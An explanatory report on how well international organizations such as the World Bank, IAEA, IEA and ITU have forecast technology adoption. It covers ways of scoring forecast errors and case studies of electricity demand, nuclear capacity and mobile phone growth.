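# How well international organizations have forecast technology adoption and impact

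## Forecasts, scenarios and targets, and how they are scored

For decades, international organizations have published figures for how quickly technologies will spread and how they will affect jobs, energy use or economic growth. Governments and companies use these figures to plan, because power stations and radio licences take years to arrange and must suit future demand. Scoring a figure means comparing it with what happened. How to do this fairly depends on whether the figure was a forecast, a scenario or a target, and on who published it for whom.

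### Four publishers

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes estimates of future mobile data traffic and of the radio spectrum needed to carry it, mainly for the national regulators who allocate spectrum. It also promotes targets for internet access. Members pay about 75% of its costs, according to the ITU's *How we are funded*. Each government chooses its own contribution, from about 20,000 to 12.7 million Swiss francs a year. Most of the rest comes from charges, such as fees for filing satellite networks. Companies and universities can join for a fee, but only governments vote, according to Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*.

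The World Bank lends to the governments of low- and middle-income countries. Its larger lending arm belongs to 189 member countries and raises most of its money on financial markets. The World Bank's *International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* explains that this arm covers its running costs with income from lending and from its own capital. A separate fund for the poorest countries depends heavily on donor governments. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports $90 billion of new projects in the 2026 fiscal year. The Bank forecasts economic growth and commodity prices, and both finance ministries and its own lending staff use these forecasts.

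The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich countries, which fund it largely in proportion to the size of their economies. Its 2024 budget was €352 million. According to the OECD's *member countries budget contributions*, the US share of the main part of the budget was 18.3% in 2023. The OECD forecasts growth, inflation and unemployment, and has published widely read work on automation and jobs.

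The International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 after an oil crisis, is an autonomous body within the OECD's framework. According to the IEA's *Structure*, energy ministers or their senior officials form its governing board and approve its work programme, and its operating budget in 2024 was €77.9 million. The IEA says that voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, paid for about a third of its spending in 2017. It issues annual forecasts for oil, gas, coal, electricity and renewables, according to JODI's *International Energy Agency (IEA)*, and every autumn it publishes a separate book of long-term scenarios, the World Energy Outlook (WEO). The WEO's main audience is governments and investors, and Carbon Brief's *IEA* (2025) ranks it among the most influential annual publications on energy and emissions.

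Governments pay for much of this work, supervise it and then read it. Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen (2021), in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*, argue that scenarios commissioned by government agencies tend to reflect political consensus and avoid novelty, because their influence depends on being credible to many parties at once. This is a reason to suspect that their numbers are too cautious, but only scoring them against outcomes can show whether they are.

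### What each kind of figure can fairly be tested on

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen. For example, the OECD expected development aid to fall by a further 5.8% in 2026, as Belga News Agency's *OECD* (2026) reported. Anyone can check that forecast against the aid statistics once they are published.

A scenario is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, and its publisher does not claim that it is the most likely future. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) documents the WEO's scenarios and states that none of them is a forecast. The Current Policies Scenario (CPS) includes only the energy policies that governments had firmly in place in August 2026 and assumes that temporary measures lapse. The Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) adds concrete proposals and official strategies, and assumes that governments renew temporary measures.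 Both project forward from a starting point without a preset outcome.

Suppose a scenario assumes cheap oil and no new subsidies, and then the oil price doubles and several governments start subsidising heat pumps. The gap between the scenario and reality reveals little about the model. A fairer test is to check which assumptions held, such as those about population, economic growth, fuel prices, technology costs and policies. It is better still to rerun the model with the true values, because any gap that remains is the model's own error.

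Readers can do some of this checking as soon as a scenario is published. The IEA acknowledges that the CPS tends to project slower growth for new technologies than in recent years, so readers can ask whether that slowdown is plausible. Outsiders can also test how much the results depend on a few inputs. Göke and colleagues recount a critique by Bill Keepin, who had worked at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, and Brian Wynne of the institute's energy scenarios. Keepin and Wynne found that simple calculations from a few key assumptions largely reproduced the output of IIASA's elaborate model, and that small changes to those assumptions altered the results.

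But where a publisher or its readers use a scenario as the expected future, it is fair to score it as a forecast, because that is the use in which its errors cost money. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) describes STEPS as intended to reflect the "prevailing direction of travel" for the energy system, which is close to an expectation. According to Energy Central's *IEA's back to the future policy analysis*, OPEC took the CPS in the 2025 WEO as proof that neither oil nor gas demand would peak, while the IEA stressed that it was one possible pathway. Scoring a scenario this way measures how good a guide it was, not whether the modelling was sound.

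Experiments suggest that people find it hard to keep forecasts and scenarios apart. *Forecasting*, a review of the field (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), describes a study in which participants received past demand for mobile phones, a statistical forecast and, in some groups, an optimistic or pessimistic story about the future. Those who read only the optimistic story adjusted the forecast more and became more confident, and those who read only the pessimistic one cut their predictions the most. In another experiment, supplying scenarios made forecasts less accurate and production decisions worse. These were laboratory experiments, so they do not show how ministries behave.

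A published figure can also change the outcome. A ministry that expects electricity demand to grow fast builds power stations, and cheap surplus power may then encourage demand. Göke and colleagues argue that scenarios influence decisions whether or not they are accurate. They add that forecasts do not always fulfil themselves, and that an optimistic forecast just before a recession might deepen it.

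A target is a level that an organization or its members want to reach by a date. The fair test is whether they reached it and, if not, how far they fell short. One IEA scenario reaches universal access to electricity by 2035 and to clean cooking by 2040. If the world doesn't achieve both until 2045, it will have missed the target, but this will be a forecasting error only if someone also predicted success. Before the date arrives, a target can still be checked by whether the required pace has any precedent. It also helps to keep the original edition, because organizations revise their scenarios. The IEA's pathway to net zero emissions by 2050 once allowed only a limited overshoot of 1.5 °C of warming. Since the 2025 edition, warming in that pathway peaks just below 1.7 °C and stays above 1.5 °C for several decades, a change the IEA attributes to persistently high emissions and slow progress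 on some policies and technologies.

An exposure estimate is the share of jobs whose tasks a technology could perform. If an economist puts that share at 40% and employment then rises, the estimate may still be right. It should be tested by checking whether machines can now do the tasks the economist judged feasible, and do them well enough. Job losses also depend on other factors, including what the machines cost, how fast employers adopt them, and whether those employers cut staff or produce more. An author who predicts a number of lost jobs by a given date has made a forecast and should be scored on it.

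### Measuring a miss

Most organizations update their projections every year or two, and each dated edition is called a vintage. Forecasting ten years ahead is harder than forecasting two, so a fair comparison uses forecasts with the same horizon. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) derives the expected spread of forecast errors as a function of the horizon.

In a hypothetical example, a technology stands at 50 units and an agency forecasts 100 in ten years, or growth of 7.2% a year. The technology reaches 250, growing 17.5% a year. If it had kept growing at its pre-forecast rate of 15% a year, it would have reached 202.

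| Projection | Units after ten years | Growth per year | Percentage error | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's forecast | 100 | 7.2% | −60% | −0.92 |
| Continued past growth | 202 | 15% | −19% | −0.21 |
| No change | 50 | 0% | −80% | −1.61 |
| Outcome | 250 | 17.5% | | |

The percentage error is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. The agency's error is (100 − 250) / 250, or −60%, and the error of the continued-growth forecast is (202 − 250) / 250, or −19%.

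*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that percentage error changes size when the forecast and outcome are swapped. Had the agency forecast 250 and the technology reached 100, the error would have been +150%, although the forecast would again have been wrong by a factor of 2.5. A forecast that is too low cannot score worse than −100%, the score for predicting zero, so forecasters judged by average percentage error have a reason to guess low.

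The log ratio removes the asymmetry. It is the natural logarithm of forecast divided by outcome, so the agency's forecast scores ln(100/250) = −0.92, and the reversed case scores +0.92. Dividing −0.92 by the ten years gives about −0.09, so the forecast fell behind the outcome by roughly 9% a year. Neither measure works when the outcome is zero, and the log ratio also fails when the forecast is zero, which is a problem for technologies that barely exist yet.

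The choice of error measure can change which forecasting method ranks first. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with older statistical methods on simulated data. On one type of series, average percentage error put a crude rule that repeats the last season in first place and Google's model in second. On the same forecasts, a measure that scales errors by the size of past changes put a classical statistical model first for every series length from 48 observations up.

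Bias is the average signed error over many forecasts, and it shows whether they run too high or too low. *An Introductory Study on Time Series Modeling and Forecasting* (2013) points out that averages of absolute errors don't show this, because they ignore direction. But large signed errors in opposite directions cancel out, so forecasts can have a bias near zero and still be very inaccurate. Log ratios also measure bias better than percentage errors do. If one forecast is double the outcome and another is half of it, their percentage errors, +100% and −50%, average to +25%, which suggests a lean towards high forecasts. Their log ratios average to zero.

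None of these numbers shows whether the forecaster had any skill. Measuring skill requires a baseline, a simple rule that the forecast should beat. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend always including naive methods in a comparison, and *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) describes dividing a method's error by the baseline's. The most popular baseline for this calculation is the random walk, which in its simplest form carries the last value forward. The invented agency missed by 150 units, which looks competent beside the 200-unit error of "no change" but is about three times the 48-unit error of continued growth. "No change" is an easy baseline to beat when something has been growing by 15% a year. The analyst should choose the baseline using only data from before the forecast and apply it to many cases, because continued growth will overshoot badly once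 a technology starts to saturate.

Some forecasters give ranges. Their 80% ranges are well calibrated if about 80% of them contain the outcome. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even with ten perfectly calibrated and independent 80% ranges, there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer contain the outcome, though less than a 1% chance that four or fewer do. Counting hits also favors very wide ranges. One remedy that Petropoulos and colleagues present is a score, where lower is better, that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside. If the outcome is 250, a range of 70 to 140 scores 70 + 10 × 110 = 1,170, and a range of 60 to 300 scores 240. The gap between two scenarios has no stated probability, so nobody can say how often the outcome should fall inside it.

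### Ceilings, and why ten vintages are not ten tests

New technologies often follow an S-curve: adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near saturation. The usual formula is the logistic equation,

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L),

where y is the current level, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential, whatever the ceiling.

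For the invented technology, with y = 50 and k = 15%, growth today is 14.25% a year if the ceiling is 1,000 units and 14.93% if it is 10,000. Ordinary year-to-year noise would hide a difference that small. The two curves are still close after ten years, at about 191 and 220 units, but after thirty years they reach about 830 and 3,100.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Below that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish one ceiling from another. Real technologies may behave similarly, because the first buyers often differ from later ones and provide little information about them. Assuming a logistic curve does produce an estimate of the ceiling, but its certainty comes from the assumption, not the data.

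Their simulation of a spreading infection also shows which way the errors tend to go. They repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the real turning point arrived, the estimated one kept landing close to the date of the forecast, which implied that growth was about to slow. They see the same pattern in decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak. An early S-curve fit is therefore likely to give a forecast that is too low for a young technology. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) notes that the fit is least certain early in a technology's life, when a forecast would be most useful.

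The difficulty is smaller when the ceiling is known independently of the curve. A share of households, for example, cannot exceed 100%. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) takes a country's total power generation as the limit for any one source, and compares that source's output with the output of everything else on the grid. If the source grows logistically, this ratio rises exponentially throughout, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

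Successive forecasts from the same agency are not independent tests of its accuracy. An agency might publish a ten-year forecast every year from 2005 to 2014 and be too low each time. If the errors were independent coin tosses, the chance of ten low results in a row would be about one in a thousand. But the 2005 and 2006 forecasts share nine years of the same history, and an unexpected boom in 2015 would fall inside all ten windows. The agency probably also kept most of its model and assumptions from one year to the next. Only two ten-year windows fit between 2005 and 2024 without overlapping, so the record is closer to two tests than to ten.

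*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests cost forecasts against past data. For each point in the past, it fits a model to the few years before, forecasts later values that are already on record, and collects the errors. The errors for a single technology are not independent, so the paper compares them with errors from artificial data put through the same procedure.

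The overlap only partly excuses the agency. By 2010 it could see that its 2005 forecast was running low, and an agency that revises upward every year and still comes in low is failing to use what it already knows. This is evidence about how the agency learns, but judging how well it forecasts technology in general requires evidence from other technologies and other decades.

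## Electricity demand and nuclear power, 1960 to 1990

Electricity has one of the longest records for judging international forecasts, because the World Bank lent heavily for power stations and later checked whether its borrowers had needed them. By 1972 more than 200 of its loans had gone at least partly to electricity supply in developing countries. World Bank evaluators noted that demand forecasts weighed heavily in the Bank's decisions to support these projects.

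A power company has to forecast annual sales and peak load, the highest demand at any moment of the year. Sales determine its income, and peak load determines how much generating capacity it must have ready.

### The World Bank checks its loans

The World Bank's *Operations Evaluation Report* (1972), a confidential draft, examined 39 loans to ten power companies in eight countries. It divided the growth each company had forecast by the growth that followed, because growth determines how much new plant a company has to build. A company that sells 100 units, forecasts 200 and reaches 180 has overestimated its future sales by 11% but its growth by 25%.

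| Years ahead | Average error, sales growth | Cases | Average error, peak-load growth | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | 28 | −13% | 33 |
| 2 | +16% | 29 | +9% | 34 |
| 3 | +16% | 29 | +15% | 35 |
| 4 | +17% | 28 | +16% | 34 |
| 5 | +20% | 20 | +12% | 31 |
| 6 | +12% | 18 | +8% | 25 |
| 7 | +15% | 12 | +10% | 17 |
| 8 | +3% | 9 | +22% | 14 |
| 9 | −3% | 4 | −15% | 10 |
| 10 | −1% | 3 | +28% | 4 |

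The staff cared most about forecasts three to seven years ahead, roughly the time it took to build a power station. In those forecasts, companies overestimated sales growth by 12% to 20% and peak-load growth by 8% to 16%. They underestimated growth in the first year. There are too few cases beyond eight years to show a pattern.

The true bias was probably larger, because the staff left out every forecast that was at least twice the actual growth. Their summary also gives an overall error of 23% for peak load, which is inconsistent with the figures by horizon. Those average about 8% when weighted by the number of cases.

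Individual forecasts were often off by much more than the average error. The standard deviation for sales was 38 percentage points, about twice the figure for a sample of mostly European industrialized countries. An earlier Bank survey, from 1970, of 75 loans in 37 countries found the same wide scatter, but an average error in sales of only 2%. The evidence from the 1960s therefore shows that forecasts were too high on average, by an amount somewhere between negligible and moderate.

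The Bank returned to the question in 1989 with a larger sample. *Review and evaluation of historic electricity forecasting experience (1960-1985)*, by Sanghvi, Vernstrom and Besant-Jones, assessed more than 200 forecasts of electricity sales from 45 countries, about 1,600 annual figures in all. It found a strong bias toward overestimation in all regions, vintages, system sizes and economic circumstances. This is stronger evidence than ten vintages from one agency, but the 45 countries weren't independent tests, since many of them went through the same oil shocks and borrowed from the same lender.

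Some of the apparent overestimate could reflect a shortage of supply, because the forecasts are scored against sales, and delays in building power stations can limit how much electricity customers buy. This was probably a small part of the overestimate in the 1972 sample, because the staff found serious power cuts in only a few places, mainly Ethiopia in 1966 and three Colombian cities in the early 1960s.

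### What the overestimates cost

Late construction also hid the forecasting errors. Generating plants in the 1972 sample came into service a year late on average, 16 months late in Mexico and seven months late elsewhere. As a result, companies had about 15% less reserve capacity than planned, even though demand had grown more slowly than they expected. If they had finished the plants on time, many would have had idle capacity.

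Ethiopia and Singapore did have idle generating capacity. In 1970 peak load was 30% below forecast in Ethiopia and 15% below in Singapore, and reserve capacity was 90% and 70% of peak demand. According to World Bank tables, the forecast for Singapore's 1967 loan put 1970 sales at 1,895 gigawatt-hours, 2% below the actual 1,942. But it put peak load at 440 megawatts, and the actual peak was 377. Customers used about as much electricity as forecast but spread their use more evenly over time than expected, so the city needed fewer power stations.

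Overestimates of electricity demand had become more costly by the early 1990s. The World Bank's *The evolution of Bank lending for infrastructure* concludes that they had encouraged power companies to build too much and had worsened the finances of most public ones. In Colombia, where cities had run short of power in the early 1960s, planners later favored projects with long lead times and high initial costs, and the country ended up with too much generating capacity. The paper reports similarly optimistic demand forecasts for almost all the infrastructure the Bank financed, except telephones.

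Rich countries made the same mistake. Washington State's public power system began building five nuclear plants to cover a shortage its forecasts predicted, and paid for them partly with municipal bonds. Those forecasts were inaccurate, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

### Why the forecasts ran high

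Forecasters assumed that past growth would continue. World electricity production grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and by about 11% in developing countries. At 8% a year, demand doubles every nine years, so planners who expected the trend to continue had to start building the next power station immediately. The Bank's paper on infrastructure describes projections that were often straight-line extensions of past trends or population growth, and that were meant more to fulfil a plan than to find out what customers wanted and would pay for.

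Energy growth stopped tracking the economy after the oil price quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, because expensive fuel led people to adopt more efficient equipment. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) looked back at long-term US energy forecasts. Koomey told Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, that forecasts were "grossly wrong" if they assumed that energy use would keep its historic relation to economic growth.

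Even where electricity demand followed the economy as expected, an error in the economic forecast could make the demand forecast wrong. Planners often derive electricity demand from forecasts of economic output, which exist for many developing countries, according to Saylor Academy's *Forecasting Electricity Demand*. Suppose electricity demand grows exactly as fast as the economy, and a finance ministry forecasts economic growth of 6% a year but the economy grows by 4%. After ten years, the forecast of demand will be 21% too high. The forecast increase in demand, which determines how much to build, will be 65% too high.

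This error continued after the 1980s. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2018) checked the forecasts that twelve utilities in the western United States made in the mid-2000s. Most had overestimated both consumption and peak demand, and a key reason was that they had assumed too much economic growth. More complex methods were only mildly associated with better accuracy.

Some forecasters also benefited from overestimating demand. *Power Scenario Paper Punjab* (2013) cites a review in which India's demand projections exceeded actual demand by 15% to 20% from 1995 to 2002. The paper attributes this to state electricity boards, which profited from exaggerating demand because state budgets depended on the projections. A lender that needs projects to finance might have a similar motive, although the Bank's own paper blames planning habits and a neglect of users' needs. None of these studies measures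 how much of the bias came from incentives rather than forecasting methods.

Planners can also have a good reason to forecast high, because they would rather pay for spare capacity than risk blackouts. Sri Lanka's forecasts were too low, and the country had endemic power shortages from 1990 to 2007. But planners can forecast demand honestly and then add a reserve. Inflating the forecast instead hides the cost of the extra capacity, and if planners then add a reserve as well, they pay twice for the same protection.

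### Could forecasters have done better?

Oil shocks are hard to predict, so a fair assessment of forecasts has to consider what forecasters could have known. US utilities are a good test because they published new projections every year. Their reliability council, NERC, began issuing national projections in 1974. Each year's projected growth rate was lower than the last, so on a chart the successive projections fan out above actual demand.

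In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) compared these projections with forecasts from simple models based on well-established techniques. Such models make a useful baseline because they don't take oil politics into account and aren't biased by an interest in building power stations. Nelson, Peck and Uhler describe their own answers as partial and recommend that planners use decision analysis to prepare for several levels of demand.

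Even without a benchmark, the fan of successive forecasts reflects badly on the forecasters. They cut their growth rate every year for more than a decade and were still too high, so they were failing to learn from their own revisions. According to NREL, a US energy laboratory, projected growth fell over two decades from between 5% and 7% a year, or more, to 2% or less. Over ten years, growth of 7% a year nearly doubles demand, while growth of 2% adds 22%.

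A later World Bank paper, *Assessing the accuracy of electricity demand forecasts in developing countries* (Steinbuks, 2017), partly defends electricity forecasting. It used data for 106 countries from 1960 to 2012 to test statistical models that forecast demand based on a country's past. The forecasts were highly accurate for most countries and clearly beat two rules of thumb, one that assumes a fixed growth rate and one that ties electricity demand to economic growth.

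The slides for *Assessing the Accuracy of Electricity Production Forecasts in Developing Countries* (Steinbuks, 2017) show an average error of 5.9% over five years. The error was 9.3% in sub-Saharan Africa and 10.5% in countries where fewer than half the people had electricity.

The advantage depends heavily on choosing the right model. When Steinbuks used the most accurate of several models for each country, which no planner could have identified in advance, the median improvement over a "no change" forecast was 79% at five years and 76% at ten. The model that was most often the most accurate uses only past values of electricity production and allows their volatility to vary. Applied to every country, it beat "no change" by 36% at five years and 23% at ten. An average of all the models did worse than "no change" at both horizons.

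Steinbuks therefore shows that electricity demand was often predictable, not that planners predicted it. The models were built in 2017, whereas the 1989 review scored forecasts that power companies had published. According to the slides, the difference arises because practitioners often use rules of thumb and face political pressure to be optimistic. Malaysia, for example, overestimated demand and built so many coal plants that its reserve reached 60%. Steinbuks warns that the models extrapolate existing trends and cope badly with unexpected events. They would probably have missed the break of 1973 too, but they would have adjusted as new data arrived.

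### Nuclear capacity in 2000

Nuclear power was harder to forecast because it had so little history. World nuclear capacity had grown from 7 gigawatts (GW) in 1965 to about 92 GW in 1975. That year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, published a forecast by Goodman and Krymm, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. They expected nuclear capacity to reach 3,600 GW by 2000, close to 40% of the world's generating capacity, and gave 5,300 GW as a hypothetical maximum.

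Most of the total, 2,600 GW, came from the OECD countries. For these the IAEA used work by national experts, carried out jointly with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. For developing countries it extended a market survey that had included missions to eleven of them. For the Soviet Union it used national plans and assumed that the Soviet program would keep its past relation to the US program, so any error in the US forecast carried over to the Soviet one. The US Atomic Energy Commission had published a similar range, 2,450 to 3,950 GW, in December 1974.

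Goodman and Krymm knew that such numbers were unstable. They listed successive forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980, which rose from 40 GW in the one made in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. They attributed the swings partly to "the optimism of the forecaster". They also discussed financing, safety and public acceptance as limits on growth, but still forecast a 39-fold increase in 25 years.

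Five years later the IAEA cut its forecast by more than half, to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW of capacity in 2000 (Krymm and Charpentier, *Nuclear Power Development*). This was still far too high. World capacity was 326 GW at the end of 1990 (Semenov, Guthrie and Tatsuta, *The future role of nuclear power in the global energy balance*, 1991) and 372 GW in 2008 (IAEA, *Nuclear's Great Expectations*), so it was about 350 GW in 2000.

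| Projection for 2000 | GW | Forecast divided by outcome | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA 1975, maximum | 5,300 | 15 | +2.72 |
| IAEA 1975, reference | 3,600 | 10 | +2.33 |
| IAEA 1980, high | 1,650 | 4.7 | +1.55 |
| IAEA 1980, low | 1,030 | 2.9 | +1.08 |
| No change from 1978 | 109 | 0.31 | −1.17 |
| No change from 1975 | 92 | 0.26 | −1.34 |

A forecast of no change, though a weak baseline for a young industry, was more accurate than the 1975 reference forecast and the high end of the 1980 range, and slightly less accurate than the low end of the 1980 range. Extrapolating past growth would have been less accurate than the no-change baseline or any of these forecasts. Nuclear capacity grew by about 36% a year from 1970 to 1975, and at that rate it would have reached about 190,000 GW in 2000, roughly 20 times the total world capacity that the IAEA expected from all sources.

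By 1980, reactor orders were a better check on forecasts than any growth rate, because reactors are ordered years before they run. Krymm and Charpentier published the order figures themselves. Orders peaked in 1974 at 52 reactors, with about 53 GW of capacity, and fell to nine reactors in 1978. Reaching even the low end of the forecast, 1,030 GW, required adding about 42 GW a year for 22 years, which is close to the rate of ordering in the industry's three best years. The high end required 70 GW a year, more than customers had ordered in any year.

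Krymm and Charpentier saw the collapse in orders but did not treat it as a guide to the future. They argued that economics could not explain it, since nuclear plants were still cheaper to run than oil-fired ones. They blamed human and political factors and hoped for more "rationality" in the assessment of nuclear power. Whether or not they were right about the costs, a forecast of capacity has to account for buyers' reasons for not ordering reactors.

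Their method made this easy to overlook. They wrote that a short-term forecast must start from construction plans and a long-term one from stated national objectives. The sum of national objectives is a target, and treating it as a forecast assumes that every government will meet its objectives.

The errors carried over into other calculations. Goodman and Krymm used the 1975 forecast to calculate how much uranium the world outside the communist countries would need, and found that this demand would nearly exhaust the assured low-cost reserves by 1990. Their reactor mix for 2000 included 856 GW of fast breeders, which produce more fuel than they consume. That is more than twice the total capacity of all the reactors running in 2000.

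### The IAEA's low and high cases since 1981

The IAEA has published a low and a high projection every year since 1981. In 2008 it described the low projection as business as usual and the high one as including announced plans and possible new policies. The agency gives no probability for the range, but a low projection that assumes little change should at least sometimes be too low.

Semenov and colleagues admitted in 1991 that actual growth "has consistently been lower than forecasted". They projected 456 to 577 GW of nuclear capacity for 2010. Actual capacity that year was about 375 GW, so even the low case was about 22% too high. At the end of 1990, reactors with a capacity of about 66 GW were under construction. If all of them had opened and no old reactor had closed, the total would have been 392 GW. Reaching the low case would have required another 64 GW from reactors not yet under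 construction.

In 2008 the IAEA projected 473 to 748 GW of nuclear capacity for 2030. It had been raising its projections for five years, and it cited better reactor performance, expensive gas and coal, energy security, and expansion plans in China and India. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened three years later. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*, the world had 377 GW in operation at the end of 2024, 64 GW under construction and 20 GW in suspended operation. If all of that runs in 2030 and nothing closes, the total will be 461 GW, so the 2008 low case will almost certainly be too high as well.

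The agency lowered its range for a time. One later edition, which Daily Energy Insider's *Analysis examines nuclear global trends* summarizes, projected between an 8% fall and a 25% rise in capacity by 2030. This is the only range here that included a decline, and it will probably contain the outcome because capacity has barely moved since then.

In 2021 the IAEA raised its nuclear power projections for the first time since Fukushima (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *IAEA projects increase in nuclear's growth for second year in a row*, 2022), and it has raised them in every edition since. The figures below also come from Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA annual report outlines growth projections for nuclear power* for 2023, World Nuclear News' *IAEA raises nuclear growth projections, with SMRs taking growing share* for 2024, and Hunt's *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (2026) for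 the 2026 edition.

| Edition | Capacity at the time (GW) | Low case for 2050 (GW) | High case for 2050 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 390 | about 400 | 873 |
| 2023 | 369 | 458 | 890 |
| 2024 | 372 | 514 | 950 |
| 2025 | 377 | 561 | 992 |
| 2026 | 377 | 641 | 1,045 |

In four years the low case rose by about 60% while capacity did not grow. Reported capacity fell from 390 to 369 GW, probably because suspended reactors were counted separately. The low case still assumes that current trends continue and that laws and policies change little. Yet to reach 641 GW, the world must add about 10.6 GW a year, net of closures, compared with about 1.5 GW a year from 1990 to 2025.

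The IAEA gives reasons to expect a faster pace. Energy crises since 2022 have made governments more concerned about energy security, and the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank have renewed their interest in nuclear power. These changes are real, but energy security was also on the 2008 list. The 64 GW under construction at the end of 2024 is about the same as in 1990, before three decades of near-stagnation.

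The low case also depends on small modular reactors, which have almost no track record. Each has a capacity of up to 300 megawatts, and the first few are only now running or under construction. In the 2025 edition's low case, they supplied 5% of new capacity by 2050. In the 2026 edition, which runs to 2060, they supply 23%, equivalent to 400 reactors of 300 megawatts each.

The IEA has reached similar numbers with its own model. Its 2025 World Energy Outlook projects nuclear capacity in 2050 of 728 GW in the Current Policies Scenario and 784 GW in the Stated Policies Scenario, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is making a comeback, says IEA*. The IEA starts from 420 GW in 2024, while the IAEA starts from 377 GW, so percentage growth is a better comparison than total capacity. By 2050, capacity grows by 73% and 87% in the IEA's two scenarios and by 70% in the IAEA's 2026 low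 case. This agreement is weak evidence that the projections are accurate, because both agencies work from much the same national policies and construction projects, as the American and international forecasters did in 1974.

The IAEA's low case projects 696 GW of nuclear capacity by 2060, an 85% increase, and its high case projects 1,284 GW, 3.4 times today's capacity. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he expected that nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, citing electrification and demand from AI data centers (Associated Press, *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, 2026). Capacity more than triples only in the high case, which includes governments' stated intentions to expand nuclear power. The IAEA describes the high case as plausible and technically feasible but does not call it likely.

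## Telephones, mobile phones and early internet commerce, 1984 to 2010

The World Bank found that demand forecasts were too optimistic in other sectors, but telephones were the exception. Phone companies in poor countries usually had more applicants than lines. When mobile phones arrived, forecasters again underestimated the number of customers, often by a factor of two or three. Forecasts of internet commerce from the same years are harder to assess because nobody had agreed on what to count.

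### A telephone within reach of everyone

In 1982 the ITU's member governments decided to set up an independent commission on expanding telecommunications worldwide. Donald Maitland, a former British ambassador, chaired it. Its report, *The Missing Link* (Independent Commission for World Wide Telecommunications Development, 1985), is usually called the Maitland report. When the commission finished it in December 1984, the world had about 600 million telephones, three-quarters of them in nine rich countries, and Tokyo had more telephones than all of Africa.

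The commission set a target of bringing virtually everyone "within easy reach of a telephone" by early in the 21st century. It called the target ambitious and tied it to a long list of actions by governments, lenders and manufacturers. It estimated that developing countries would need to invest $12 billion a year, up from about $8 billion in 1983.

The commission's plan relied on a fixed network, in which a pair of wires normally runs from each customer to a local exchange. Those wires made up about 30% of the capital cost in towns and as much as 80% in remote areas, where a line cost about five times as much as in towns. It recommended digital exchanges, and satellite or radio links for places that cables could not reach cheaply. Its technology chapter mentions the "cellular concept" once, as a way to make better use of scarce frequencies.

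Cellular networks removed the most expensive part of that plan. One mast serves everyone within range, and operators can connect masts through the existing fixed network. In Cambodia, where civil war had wrecked the fixed network, mobile subscribers outnumbered fixed telephones within a year of the first service in late 1992, according to ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Report 1999*. By 1999, five mobile companies were competing there, all with foreign investors, whereas the commission had expected much of the investment to come from phone companies' own profits, aid and export credits.

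ITU (2000) reported that Latin America had 100,000 mobile subscribers in 1990 and over 39 million in 1999. In a 1998 speech published by the ITU (1998), Maitland was still asking whether the link was missing, and ITU (2002) still described the commission's goal as realistic and achievable. By the end of 2010 the ITU counted 5.3 billion mobile subscriptions in a world of about 6.9 billion people. Nobody can say exactly when the world met the target, or whether it fully did, because the commission never defined "easy reach". But the world was much closer to it than in 1984, when two-thirds of people had no access to a telephone.

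### What forecasters expected of mobile phones

In a report released in October 1999, the ITU forecast more than half a billion mobile users by the end of the decade. This was close to the 482 million at the end of 1999, according to figures collected by UMTS World, but the forecast was made only months ahead. The ITU also expected the industry to take a little over two decades to reach its first billion subscribers. This was right, as the first commercial network opened in Tokyo in 1979 and the total passed one billion in 2002.

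The ITU was less accurate about when mobile phones would overtake fixed lines. A summary it published in August 1999 put the date towards the end of the next decade. The *Executive Summary* of the finished report moved it to around the middle of that decade. Mobile phones had overtaken fixed lines by the end of 2003, when the ITU counted 1.35 billion mobile subscribers and 1.2 billion fixed lines, according to Converge Digest's *ITU Counts 1.35 billion Mobile Subscribers Worldwide* (2004).

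The ITU could have arrived at such a late date by assuming that the gap between fixed lines and mobile subscribers would keep closing at its 1998 pace. At the end of that year, fixed lines outnumbered mobile subscribers by more than 300 million, or more than two to one. Mobile companies had added about 100 million customers during the year and fixed networks about half as many, so the gap was shrinking by some 50 million a year and would take more than six years to close. But mobile companies added 170 million customers in 1999 and 237 million in 2000.

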